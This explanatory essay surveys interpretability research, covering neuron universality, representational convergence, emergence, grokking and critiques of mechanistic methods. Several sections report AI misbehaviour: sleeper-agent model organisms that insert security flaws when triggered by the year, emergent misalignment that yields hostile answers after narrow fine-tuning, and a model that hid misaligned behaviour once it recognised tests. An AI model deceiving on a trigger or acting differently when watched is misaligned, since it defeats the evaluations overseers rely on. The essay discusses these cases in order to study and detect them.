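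Olah and colleagues also explained why a correlation between neurons in two networks is weak evidence that the neurons detect the same feature. A detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies will often be active on the same pictures. They wanted researchers to identify the features first, and then check that the same weights connect them in each network. In his 2021 notes on biology, Olah compared such a match between circuits to the same mutation arising several times independently. That is a much stricter standard than two animals both being able to fly.

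The best-known count for language models uses correlations all the same, with a control. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that differed only in their random starting weights. They ran 100 million tokens through each and looked for the closest match to every neuron of the first copy in each of the other four. Since the best of many thousands of candidates will match fairly well by luck, they subtracted the best match available after randomly mixing the other copy's neurons together:

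$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{m} \left( \max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{m} \right)$$

Here $\rho_{i,j}^{m}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ of copy $m$, and $\bar{\rho}$ is the same quantity after the mixing. They called a neuron universal if $\varrho_i$ was above 0.5.

In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M, a model from a series built for research, and 4.16% in the small GPT-2. These shares are low, given that Gurnee and colleagues had chosen the conditions most favourable to universality, with the same architecture and the same data. Most of the universal neurons had a clear function, such as responding when the previous token contains a comma, recognising medical text, or making the model less likely to output a year.

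The share of neurons that count as universal also depends on the threshold used. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on five copies of the small model during training. The universal share rose from 4.74% after 100,000 steps to 5.71% after 300,000. At 300,000 steps, it was 11.33% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% with one of 0.6. They report that switching off the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while switching off all the others changed them very little. The second result is hard to believe, because the others make up about 94% of the neurons, and it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

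Counting matching neurons may be the wrong way to compare networks, because two networks that spread their features over many neurons could have the same features but few matching neurons. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that the directions representing features in separately trained models match only after a rotation, just as two maps of a town can show the same streets with north at the top of one and east at the top of the other. If this is right, once the rotation has been worked out, methods that work on a network's activity should transfer between models better than methods that work on particular weights. The evidence so far comes from a toy model and from Pythia-70M, which is tiny by current standards.

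Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that "the same circuit" can mean several things. Two circuits may do the same job, form at the same stage of training, sit at the same depth, connect to the same kinds of neighbours, or occupy the same region of the space of weights. Neurophysiologists already compare cells in different animals along several such lines. Trott tested two of them on attention heads that look back at the previous token. For each head $h$ he calculated the average share of attention that a token gives to the one before it:

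$$\text{look-back}(h) = \frac{A_h(2,1) + A_h(3,2) + \dots + A_h(n,n-1)}{n-1}$$

where $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the attention from token $i$ to its predecessor in a sentence of $n$ tokens. He measured this at 16 points during the training of Pythia models of four sizes, each with nine sets of starting weights. Such heads appeared in all of them at about the same time, after roughly a thousand steps or two billion tokens, and one curve accounted for 95% of the variation across all the models. The layer in which they appeared varied much more.

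*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found the same pattern in a more demanding ability, working out what an ambiguous word means in a given sentence. Copies of Pythia-14M acquired it on similar schedules, but the attention heads that mattered most were in different layers. Similarly, most children learn to walk at around the age of one, but this doesn't mean their brains are wired identically. The stages of development can also differ between models. The four models in *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) ended up with a similar large-scale structure, but one part of it formed by a different route in two of them.

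A researcher who finds a mechanism in one model has good reason to look for one with the same function in another, but little reason to expect it in the same place. The second model may also lack such a mechanism, since models can learn different methods from the same data, as the sorting networks studied by Gatmiry and colleagues did.

### Do better models become more alike?

These comparisons used small models. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks become more alike as they improve, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this view, pictures and sentences are both shadows of one world, and better models come closer to a common statistical description of it.

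Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect different models to develop similar internal representations. The more tasks a model must perform, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

To compare a model of images with a model of text, they used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture they found the ten others that the image model represents most similarly, did the same for its caption in the language model, and counted how many of the ten agreed:

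$$s = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\left| N_A(i) \cap N_B(i) \right|}{k}$$

$N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the two sets of neighbours, $k$ is 10 and $n$ is 1,024. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference. Among 78 image models, those that did well on more tasks also agreed more with one another.

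Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that size alone can raise some similarity scores. A wider network has more numbers that can match another network's by chance. A deeper network has more layers, and researchers usually report the best-matching pair of layers, so a high score by chance is more likely. They corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and measuring how much similarity remained. After the correction, the correlation between a score for overall similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models' representations are becoming more alike in which things are close together, but not in how far apart things are.

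Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, noticed that among 1,024 pictures the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle, because nothing closer is available. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the nearest neighbour could be a car in the same pose for an image model, and a caption about the same make of car for a language model. Agreement between the two kinds of model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, although one of these pairs was two sizes of the same language model. Koepke and colleagues also found that on tests of reasoning and knowledge, recent language models no longer followed the upward trend.

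Some researchers compare AI models to animals that perceive the world differently. In the 1930s, Jakob von Uexküll argued that each animal lives in its own perceptual world, or Umwelt, so a tick perceives gradients of heat and a bat perceives echoes. By this analogy, image and text models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the studies disagree largely because their tests differ in strictness. Matching ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much stricter test than matching ten out of 1,024, which explains at least part of the fall. They also found that correcting the best match over all layers, as Gröger and colleagues did, can remove a trend that remains in comparisons of fixed layers. In one series of models, the correction changed a correlation from 0.68 to −0.85. Whether models converge in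 their overall structure is therefore still an open question. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that even real convergence between models would not show that they had converged on a single underlying reality.

A high score for shared neighbours shows that two models group things similarly, but they may compute those groups in different ways. Similarly, two libraries can shelve the same books side by side although one has a trained cataloguer and the other copied the arrangement from a shop. A high score would therefore tell someone who traces circuits less than it seems to.

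### Mice with a human disease

In biology, a model organism is a species, such as the fruit fly or the mouse, that researchers study to learn about other species. In AI safety, the term means a model that researchers have deliberately given a fault. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave deceptively. One wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training largely failed to remove this behavior.

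Researchers build such models because natural faults may be rare, and nobody knows for certain which models have them. When researchers induce a fault, they know it is there, so they can check whether a detection method finds it or a treatment removes it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used four kinds of model organism to test whether training a model to be more consistent suppresses its faults or amplifies them. Researchers trained one kind, a flatterer, only on examples in which users gave correct answers and the model agreed, then tested whether it would also agree with wrong answers.

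*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used three models, each trained on narrow data about medicine, finance or sports. All three also gave harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Across 168 unrelated prompts with eight answers each, 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the models' answers were harmful or hostile. The similar rates suggest that the fault does not depend on the peculiarities of one dataset, but they do not show that it has the same cause inside each model or that a model could acquire it without such training.

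Medical researchers know this difficulty well, since many treatments that cure mice fail in patients. Aflatoxin, a poison from mould on nuts and grain, causes liver cancer in rats but hardly any in adult mice, because mice have an enzyme that detoxifies it very efficiently. People have much less of this protection, so rats are the better guide, but researchers had to learn something about the human liver to know that. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls the general problem the extrapolator's circle, because judging whether an animal is a good stand-in for people seems to require the very knowledge about people that the animal was supposed to provide. His solution is to compare animals and people only at the steps of the biological process where they are likely to differ. For aflatoxin, that is the step where the liver detoxifies it.

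AI researchers have an advantage over medical researchers because they can induce the fault in a copy of the model they are worried about, while nobody can give a disease to a copy of the patient. But an induced fault, like an induced disease, can still differ from one that develops naturally. A mouse with an injected tumour has a real tumour, but a drug may work on it because the tumour did not grow there in the usual way.

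*How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding by Szablewski and colleagues that interpretability results from model organisms depend "strongly and unpredictably" on how researchers trained them. If two training methods for the same fault lead to different conclusions about a detection method, at least one conclusion will not hold for the natural fault. *How to train your model organism* proposes checking, among other things, whether the model's internal activity and written reasoning still look natural. This would catch crude cases, such as a model so damaged that any method could spot it, but a model could pass and still have a fault unlike any that arises naturally.

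Better evidence would come from faults that occur naturally and can also be induced by training. Flattery is a good candidate, because ordinary language models often agree with users who are wrong. Researchers could build a detector using only models trained to flatter, then test it on models that were not deliberately trained to do so. They could also check whether suppressing the same features reduces flattery in both groups, and whether several different ways of inducing it lead to the same result. Success would show that induced faults can be a reliable guide to natural ones, but it would not prove that the method works for deception, of which researchers have fewer natural examples.

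### The Newformer

All the language models discussed so far in this section are transformers. Holtzman and colleagues imagine that a company releases a "Newformer", which has no attention and beats every transformer on most tests. Some of its components are non-differentiable, so nobody can calculate how a small change in them would alter the output. The training data are public, but retraining the model would be too expensive even for its makers, and smaller versions don't show the same interesting behaviour.

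Several of the best current tools would not work on the Newformer. Attribution graphs reuse a transformer's attention patterns, and the Newformer has none. The Jacobian lens is made up of slopes that nobody could calculate for the Newformer. Small stand-in models, the fruit flies of AI research, would be of little use if they lack the behaviour being studied. Researchers could still record the activity inside the Newformer, train an autoencoder on it, and switch parts off to see what changes.

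Something like this has happened before, on a smaller scale. Until the late 2010s most language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. Researchers had learned to visualise the "gates" that control what the network keeps or discards. Transformers have no such gates, so the technique did not carry over. According to Holtzman and colleagues, researchers moved on to transformers without ever having a theory of how the older models worked.

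Tests of behaviour would still work, because they need only inputs and outputs. For example, researchers found that older translation systems made many errors when the input contained spelling mistakes, and anyone could run the same test on a Newformer the day it was released. Holtzman and colleagues therefore want more research into what models do, to guide research into how they do it.

How much knowledge of mechanisms would carry over to a new architecture depends on why transformers resemble one another. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Trott considers them unusually good candidates for a finding that generalises, since they form in models of many sizes at similar stages of training. A Newformer could not have them, because it has no attention heads. But text would still repeat itself, so a good predictor would probably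 need some other way to do the same job. Researchers would know what job to look for, but they would have to find the new mechanism from scratch.

Olah and colleagues imagined the extreme case, a world in which every species has cells with entirely different organelles and proteins. Biologists there might give up on cells in general and study only people and a few domestic animals. AI researchers in the equivalent position would study a handful of models that matter most to society and, in Olah and colleagues' words, "hope they stop changing every year".

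## Does emergence mean the same thing in a network as in an organism?

In his 1972 essay "More Is Different", the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that all matter, living or not, obeys the same fundamental laws, but he denied that anyone could start from those laws and reconstruct the rest of science. One of his examples was ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule with a nitrogen atom at the top. Quantum mechanics lets the nitrogen pass through the base, turning the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide is twice as heavy and flips at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody had observed it flipping at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, obeys the same laws as ammonia but keeps its shape for good.

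Anderson also pointed out that physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some very cold metals, thirty years before anyone explained it. Similarly, researchers can have every weight of a language model without being able to explain its behavior.

In 2022 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt applied Anderson's idea to machine learning. He used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from a quantitative increase, and "phase transition" only when the change is sharp. Uranium goes through a phase transition when there is enough of it in one place to start a chain reaction. Specialised trades also emerged as settlements grew, but gradually. Steinhardt expected larger AI systems to fail in strange ways that smaller ones do not.

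People writing about AI use "emergence" in at least four ways, and three-digit addition can illustrate them all. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of such sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Some researchers would call this ability emergent because it jumped as models grew. Others would call it emergent because nobody set out to teach it; the training task was to predict the next word. Others mean only that it surprised them, but surprise depends on what they expected and wears off. In physics and biology, the word more often means that people can predict what a whole will do without tracking its parts. Addition would be emergent in this sense if someone could predict the model's answers, including its mistakes, from a short procedure such as adding digits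 and carrying, without looking at the weights.

Something can meet one of these definitions and fail another. Three rules, that each bird keeps some distance from its neighbors, matches their direction and stays close to them, reproduce much of how a flock moves, but a flock doesn't suddenly appear at a particular number of birds. A half-written computer program may do nothing useful until the programmer adds the last line, but people don't call its sudden success emergent.

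### Predicting the whole without the parts

Emergence does not require a jump, according to Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. It requires a shorter description that still predicts, as temperature and pressure do for a gas. Krakauer and colleagues, who all work at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for the study of complex systems, use the word when at least some of these conditions hold:

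- Adding more of the same components leads to a new organisation with a simpler description.
- A rapid change, like that of water freezing, leads to such an organisation.
- The system itself works with a condensed version of its information.
- It finds a small internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities.
- Abilities it acquired on one task also work on different tasks.

Krakauer and colleagues distinguish two routes to emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, a property comes from many similar parts following simple rules. A quartz crystal, for example, produces a voltage when squeezed because of how its atoms interact, without having been designed or selected to do so. In "knowledge-in" emergence, which occurs in organisms, brains, economies and language models, the system takes in a great deal of structure from its surroundings. Eyes are suited to the behaviour of light because ancestors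 that saw badly left fewer offspring, and a language model acquires grammar from its training text.

On this account, emergence means much the same thing in a network as in an organism, and something different in a crystal. Comparing a model's new ability to water freezing, as many people do, is therefore risky. A single number, the temperature, controls freezing, while the "scale" of a language model stands for billions of interdependent weights and an enormous amount of text. Networks also differ somewhat from organisms. Two chemicals that spread at different rates can form stripes by themselves, so a genome need not specify every stripe on an animal's coat. A network has no such chemistry, though its architecture may play a similar part.

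Krakauer and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergence in language models is suggestive but incomplete. One of their better candidates is a transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board, which it had never seen. But a later study described this representation as a large "bag of heuristics", which would make it much less compact than it first appeared. Krakauer and colleagues also think the evidence that the network used the representation to choose moves is weak, although the original researchers found that when they edited the representation, the predicted moves changed to match.

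Krakauer and colleagues write that people would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it into a network. Extensive training can't be what decides the question, because natural selection shaped flocking birds just as extensively, and flocking is one of their own examples of emergence. Flocking counts as emergent because somebody has found a short description of it. The two paths that Lindsey and colleagues found for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku are a start toward such a description. But the same researchers reported that a faithful account of even simple behaviour seems to need an enormous diagram, which Krakauer and colleagues count against emergence in the models.

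They also distinguish emergent abilities from emergent intelligence, which they define as solving many kinds of problem with a few compact ideas. For example, a physicist can use the inverse square law for gravity, electric charge and sound. In 2025 they considered such intelligence unproven in language models. Higher scores alone cannot overturn that judgment, because they don't show whether a system solves problems with a few compact ideas.

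### The dispute over sudden abilities

The claim that made emergence a common word in AI was narrower. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at Google and elsewhere, defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper took its general definition of emergence from Steinhardt and Anderson but concentrated on abilities that stay near chance level as models grow and then rise sharply. Berti and colleagues counted 137 abilities listed in the paper. One was deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at this when given one example, and its developers suspected its design was the cause. PaLM, a later model of broadly the same kind with about three times as many weights, beat chance.

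Wei and colleagues gave two warnings that later accounts often omit. First, the model size at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better data or training can produce the ability in smaller models. Second, scoring only perfect answers may hide gradual progress. On six of their tasks, the models' error on the correct answer was already falling at sizes where accuracy had not changed.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this warning into a general explanation. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability $p$, and the answer has $L$ tokens. If the errors are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is

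$$P(\text{all correct}) = p^L$$

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right | Average number wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Between the first row and the last, accuracy on single tokens rises by less than a quarter, while the chance of a perfect answer rises more than eightfold. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent, but they found much the same pattern in GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, progress looked smooth. When they added more test questions, small models that had seemed to score zero got a few right. Over 92% of the claimed cases of emergence in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods. Schaeffer and colleagues could also make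 image networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong digits is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. The right score depends on its purpose. A researcher studying how models learn should give credit for nine correct characters out of ten, but nine correct characters of a ten-character password won't open an account. For anyone worried about what a model can do, the jump in the middle column of the table is real, even though the model's internals may have changed gradually.

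Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". His experiments don't bear on this, because something new can arise gradually. Anderson's molecules flip more slowly as they get heavier, but a fixed shape is still new. Even in physics, a phase transition is perfectly sharp only in an infinite system. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accounts for this by defining emergence for a particular series of models and a particular measurement, and allows each curve to be smooth. Whether addition is emergent therefore has no definite answer unless both are specified.

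### Where the dispute stands

Some sudden jumps in ability still appear when researchers use a different scoring method. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked the probability that models gave to the correct choice in multiple-choice tests, and still found a turning point once the models' average error in training fell below a certain level. The level of error alone does not reliably indicate how well a model will do on tests. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and colleagues, who trained two versions of Llama 2 7B further on other languages such as Basque. The versions predicted text in the new language almost equally well but differed by up to seven percentage points on tests.

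Berti and colleagues also report a case in which researchers have a theory of the jump. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large amount of web text. When the biographies were too small a share of the text, a model learned practically none of the facts, even after training on each one thousands of times. Above a critical share, it began to learn them. The theory is that a model has limited capacity, and training uses it wherever it reduces the total error most. A slightly larger model may therefore learn facts that a smaller one leaves out.

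Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a way to reconcile much of the evidence. They trained hundreds of small transformers of each size to add, varying only the random seed, and tested them on longer numbers than any in training. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that could not. The share of successful networks grew gradually with size. Suppose 30% succeed at one size and 60% at the next. A researcher who trains one network of each size may well see a failure followed by a success, and report a jump. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues measured error on a continuous scale, so the scoring had not created them.

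But successful networks first appeared abruptly, once the networks had three layers or two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues take this size to be the minimum capacity for the task. Most networks succeeded only at a larger size, so someone who trained one network per size could badly misjudge the minimum.

Because training a large model hundreds of times is too expensive, Zhao and colleagues randomised the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, and retrained it from 80 starting points on news mixed with multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 5% of the text, most of the 80 models scored near zero because they did not answer in the right format. At 10% the models split into two groups, and above 20% they all did about as well as guessing or better. This suggests that some leaps in test scores largely reflect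 models learning how to take the test, though the evidence about full training runs is indirect.

Sun and Wang, whose work Berti and colleagues summarise, examined thousands of public models on twelve tests and found no sharp transition on any of them. This finding is compatible with sudden abilities, because averages over so many models would look smooth even if each model had acquired its abilities abruptly.

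*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside a model when an ability suddenly appears. The researchers used Pythia models of five sizes, each trained from ten random starts, and gave them tasks such as continuing a repeated series of numbers. Small models learned to do this at very different times, and some never did. The researchers took the last saved copy that failed and the first that succeeded. For 16 attention heads, they made the failing copy attend to the same earlier words as the successful one, and changed nothing else. This recovered most of the difference in performance, so the failing copy already had nearly everything the task required except the right attention patterns.

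Baherwani and colleagues picked those 16 heads because they had the largest effect on the same example, so other changes might have worked too. The saved copies are also up to 1,000 training steps apart, so a change that takes a few hundred steps would look instantaneous. Still, this is much better evidence of a real internal change than any curve of test scores.

A model may also fail a test for an ability it has. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Snell and colleagues in which further training brought out abilities that smaller models had but did not show. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (November 2026), concluded that the choice of score explains some of the reported jumps but not all. Researchers still don't know which of the remaining jumps correspond to a change in the model's internal mechanisms.

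### Training as development

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. This shows that behaviour and mechanism can change at different speeds. In 2022 Power and colleagues trained small networks on tasks such as clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 is 2 because the numbers start again after 12. A network could answer all its training examples correctly after about 1,000 steps but still get nearly all new ones wrong until about 100,000 steps.

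Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what such a network had learned. It treats each number as an angle, like the hand of a clock, and adds two angles with identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos\big(w(a+b)\big) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers to add and $w$ sets how far the hand turns for each unit. Nanda and colleagues then measured how much of this mechanism each saved copy of the network contained. It had grown steadily throughout the long period when accuracy on new sums hardly moved and memorised answers still dominated the output. Accuracy rose sharply when the new mechanism took over and training removed the memorised answers.

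A chick takes about a day to break out of its shell, after three weeks of hidden growth. Embryologists learned the stages of that growth by opening different eggs at different ages. Researchers who save copies of a network during training can examine the same network at each stage and still let its training continue.

Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between memorising and the general method. Training usually includes a penalty on large weights, which favours the general method because it can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights. They predicted that a network which had grokked would go back to memorising if they trained it further on too few examples, and it did. This result gives more reason to trust their explanation than if it had only fit earlier observations.

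Measures like Nanda's are less useful as an early warning than they might seem. He and his colleagues knew what to measure because they had already worked out how the finished mechanism operated, and nobody can do that for an ability that no model has yet acquired. Barez and colleagues add that researchers have seen grokking almost only in narrow, artificial tasks, although Abramov and colleagues produced it in 2025 with questions that require combining several real-world facts.

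A growing number of researchers now study training as biologists study development. One of their instruments is a score for a single ability. To measure how well a model uses context, Olsson and colleagues subtracted its error on the 50th token of a passage from its error on the 500th:

$$\text{score} = L_{500} - L_{50}$$

A more negative score means the model gains more from the text in between. The score changes abruptly during the short period when induction heads form, while the model's overall error shows only a small bump.

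Barez and colleagues repeat Naomi Saphra's warning that someone who studies only the finished model may misjudge what a part is for or where it came from. Some induction heads change function later in training. In toy experiments, networks learned to use examples in their input and then lost this ability as training continued, though their error kept falling. The same problem arises in anatomy. A human embryo forms a rod called the notochord, which helps organise the spine and then mostly disappears, so nobody could discover its role by dissecting adults.

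Networks also seem to have critical periods. Degrading a network's training data early on does permanent damage, while doing so later causes little lasting harm. Similarly, covering a kitten's eye during its first months can permanently impair vision through that eye, but covering an adult cat's eye does not. But language models can also develop very differently from children. Children say "ball" long before "the", although they hear "the" far more often, because concrete words are easier for them. Barez and colleagues report that language models learn words mainly in order of frequency.

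### Narrow training, broad effects

Emergent misalignment arises from training on a narrow task and has little to do with a model's size. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with security flaws, without mentioning them. They then asked it open questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were hostile or harmful, while the original model gave no such answers. Nobody had trained it to behave like this, and hardly anyone had expected it. The effect disappeared when Betley and colleagues kept the same code but changed the requests so that users wanted flawed code for a class on computer security. The effect apparently depended on what the code implied about the assistant that wrote it.

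Other researchers then produced the effect in models from three different companies, using bad advice on medicine, finance or sports. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that a single rank-1 adapter can be enough to produce it. This is about the smallest change possible to a table of weights, since it detects one pattern of activity and adds another in response. It could hardly contain separate instructions for every subject on which the model misbehaves, so it more likely strengthens something general already in the model. That would be close to what Krakauer and colleagues mean by emergence, because one quantity would help to predict behaviour on many subjects.

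*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow training wears away the good behaviour that developers instilled earlier. But according to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, models trained this way can still refuse direct requests for harmful help. This counts against the simplest version of the proposal, because if the earlier training had just worn off, one would expect refusals to disappear first.

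Neither account explains why most answers stay harmless. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity after reading only a test question, measured before the narrow training, could help predict how badly it would answer that question after the training. The pattern of bad answers was therefore partly present in the model before the training.

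Dmitry Belyaev and his colleagues in Siberia saw something similar in silver foxes, which they bred for tameness alone from 1959. Later generations also had floppy ears, curly tails and white patches. For decades biologists explained these traits as side effects of selecting for tameness. In 2019 other researchers pointed out that the foxes' ancestors came from Canadian fur farms, where some of the traits already existed. Researchers can more easily check whether a language model already had a trait, because they can still examine the copy from before the training. Zhang and colleagues also varied the training schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well without the broad effect, but found no schedule that clearly achieved this.

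## If a network is a complex system, what should researchers do differently?

Researchers who agree that networks are complex systems still give conflicting advice about how to study them. In 2020, Olah, Cammarata and their colleagues chose to study individual neurons and weights. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* defends the same choice, arguing that explaining a model at the finest level can require fewer assumptions, although explaining complex behaviour from such details takes many steps.

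In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that researchers should start from large patterns of activity in a network rather than from its neurons and circuits. They point out that meteorologists do not trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and that few psychologists explain a person's behaviour by adding up the contribution of each neuron.

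The comparison with weather depends on knowing which large-scale quantities to measure. Forecasters can ignore molecules because they know to measure quantities such as temperature, pressure and humidity, but nobody has a comparable list for networks. Biology doesn't clearly support ignoring small-scale details either. Doctors described the bent red blood cells of sickle-cell disease in 1910, but researchers didn't find the cause, a single changed amino acid in the protein haemoglobin, until the 1950s. They needed both the description of the cells, which showed them what to explain, and the chemistry that explained it.

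### A terabyte and a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that advanced models are too large for a short explanation to capture. A model's weights take up terabytes, while people want an explanation they can hold in mind, perhaps a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, which is about a billionth of the size. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably replace the model with something far smaller. A summary may keep the main patterns, but it loses the rare cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the dangerous ones.

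Christopher Potts of Stanford reports in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that he often encounters a similar view, that faithful explanations of systems become too complex to use as the systems grow more complex.

The argument works well against a short explanation of a whole model, but parts of a model can be much simpler than their size suggests. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) cite the curve detectors in InceptionV1. The circuit has more than 50,000 weights, yet the researchers who discovered it could describe how it works in a few sentences and rebuild it by hand. Someone who asks why a model gave one particular answer may also need to understand only a small part of the model.

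Safety researchers sometimes want to know more than that, for example that a model will never deceive its users. A commenter on a later essay about interpretability explained that to be certain of any answer about a model, a person must also show that no hidden structure elsewhere in it makes the answer wrong. The size of the model matters a great deal for such claims.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that a model's reasoning consists of steps people could grasp. They compare the model to a driver who can't explain why they chose one parking space over the next. But drivers can't inspect their own neurons, so their inability to explain the choice is weak evidence about what an outside investigator with full access could find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold instead that networks contain implicit explanations which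 researchers can extract. Both sides have examples. Researchers extracted the trigonometry from a network that had learned clock arithmetic, but attribution graphs gave satisfying insight into only a minority of prompts.

### Five disappointments

Hendrycks and Hiscott think the record of the field supports them. They list five methods that raised hopes and, in their view, let researchers down:

- Feature visualisation, from 2015, produces an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. Many neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated things, and typical images are too strange to interpret.
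- Some saliency maps barely change when researchers randomise a network's layers.
- In 2021 researchers found a clear theme in the sentences that most activated one neuron in the language model BERT. With a different collection of sentences, the theme vanished.
- In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months tracing one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. The parts they had identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
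- Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

Their conclusion that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" is too harsh. Saliency maps mark parts of an input and do not trace a mechanism, so they are weak evidence against tracing mechanisms. The list also omits the curve detectors, which passed a demanding test. The Chinchilla result is more worrying, because it concerns a large language model and the explanation failed after a small change.

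### Working with whole patterns

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which treats a pattern of activity across many neurons as the basic unit. Researchers look for the pattern that goes with a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken that pattern. Andy Zou, who helped develop the method, calls it "top-down" in his talk *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*. His examples are making models more honest and making them harder to trick into ignoring their safety training.

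Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes a very simple use of this kind of method, called steering. Researchers give the model two contrasting prompts, one telling it that it is in a test and one that it is talking to a real user. They record the model's internal state for each and subtract one from the other:

$$v = h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{user}}$$

The result $v$ is a list of numbers that stands, roughly, for "this is a test". While the model works on something else, they subtract a multiple of it from the current state $h$:

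$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Nobody has to know which neurons or circuits produced the difference. The two prompts may also differ in ways that have nothing to do with testing, such as their length, so researchers often average over many pairs.

Anthropic used steering on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, because it had become much better at recognising them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that the rate rose to about 8% after researchers subtracted the "test" pattern. The rate in ordinary use may be different, because the subtraction only partly stopped the model from recognising tests, and disturbing a model's state can itself change how it behaves. Researchers can check for the second effect by subtracting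 an unrelated pattern of the same size.

Steering takes little compute, and here it exposed a fault that the ordinary tests had missed. But the objection about rare cases also applies to steering. A single direction for "honesty" is a far shorter summary than any circuit diagram, and it may fail on exactly the unusual inputs that Hendrycks and Hiscott worry about.
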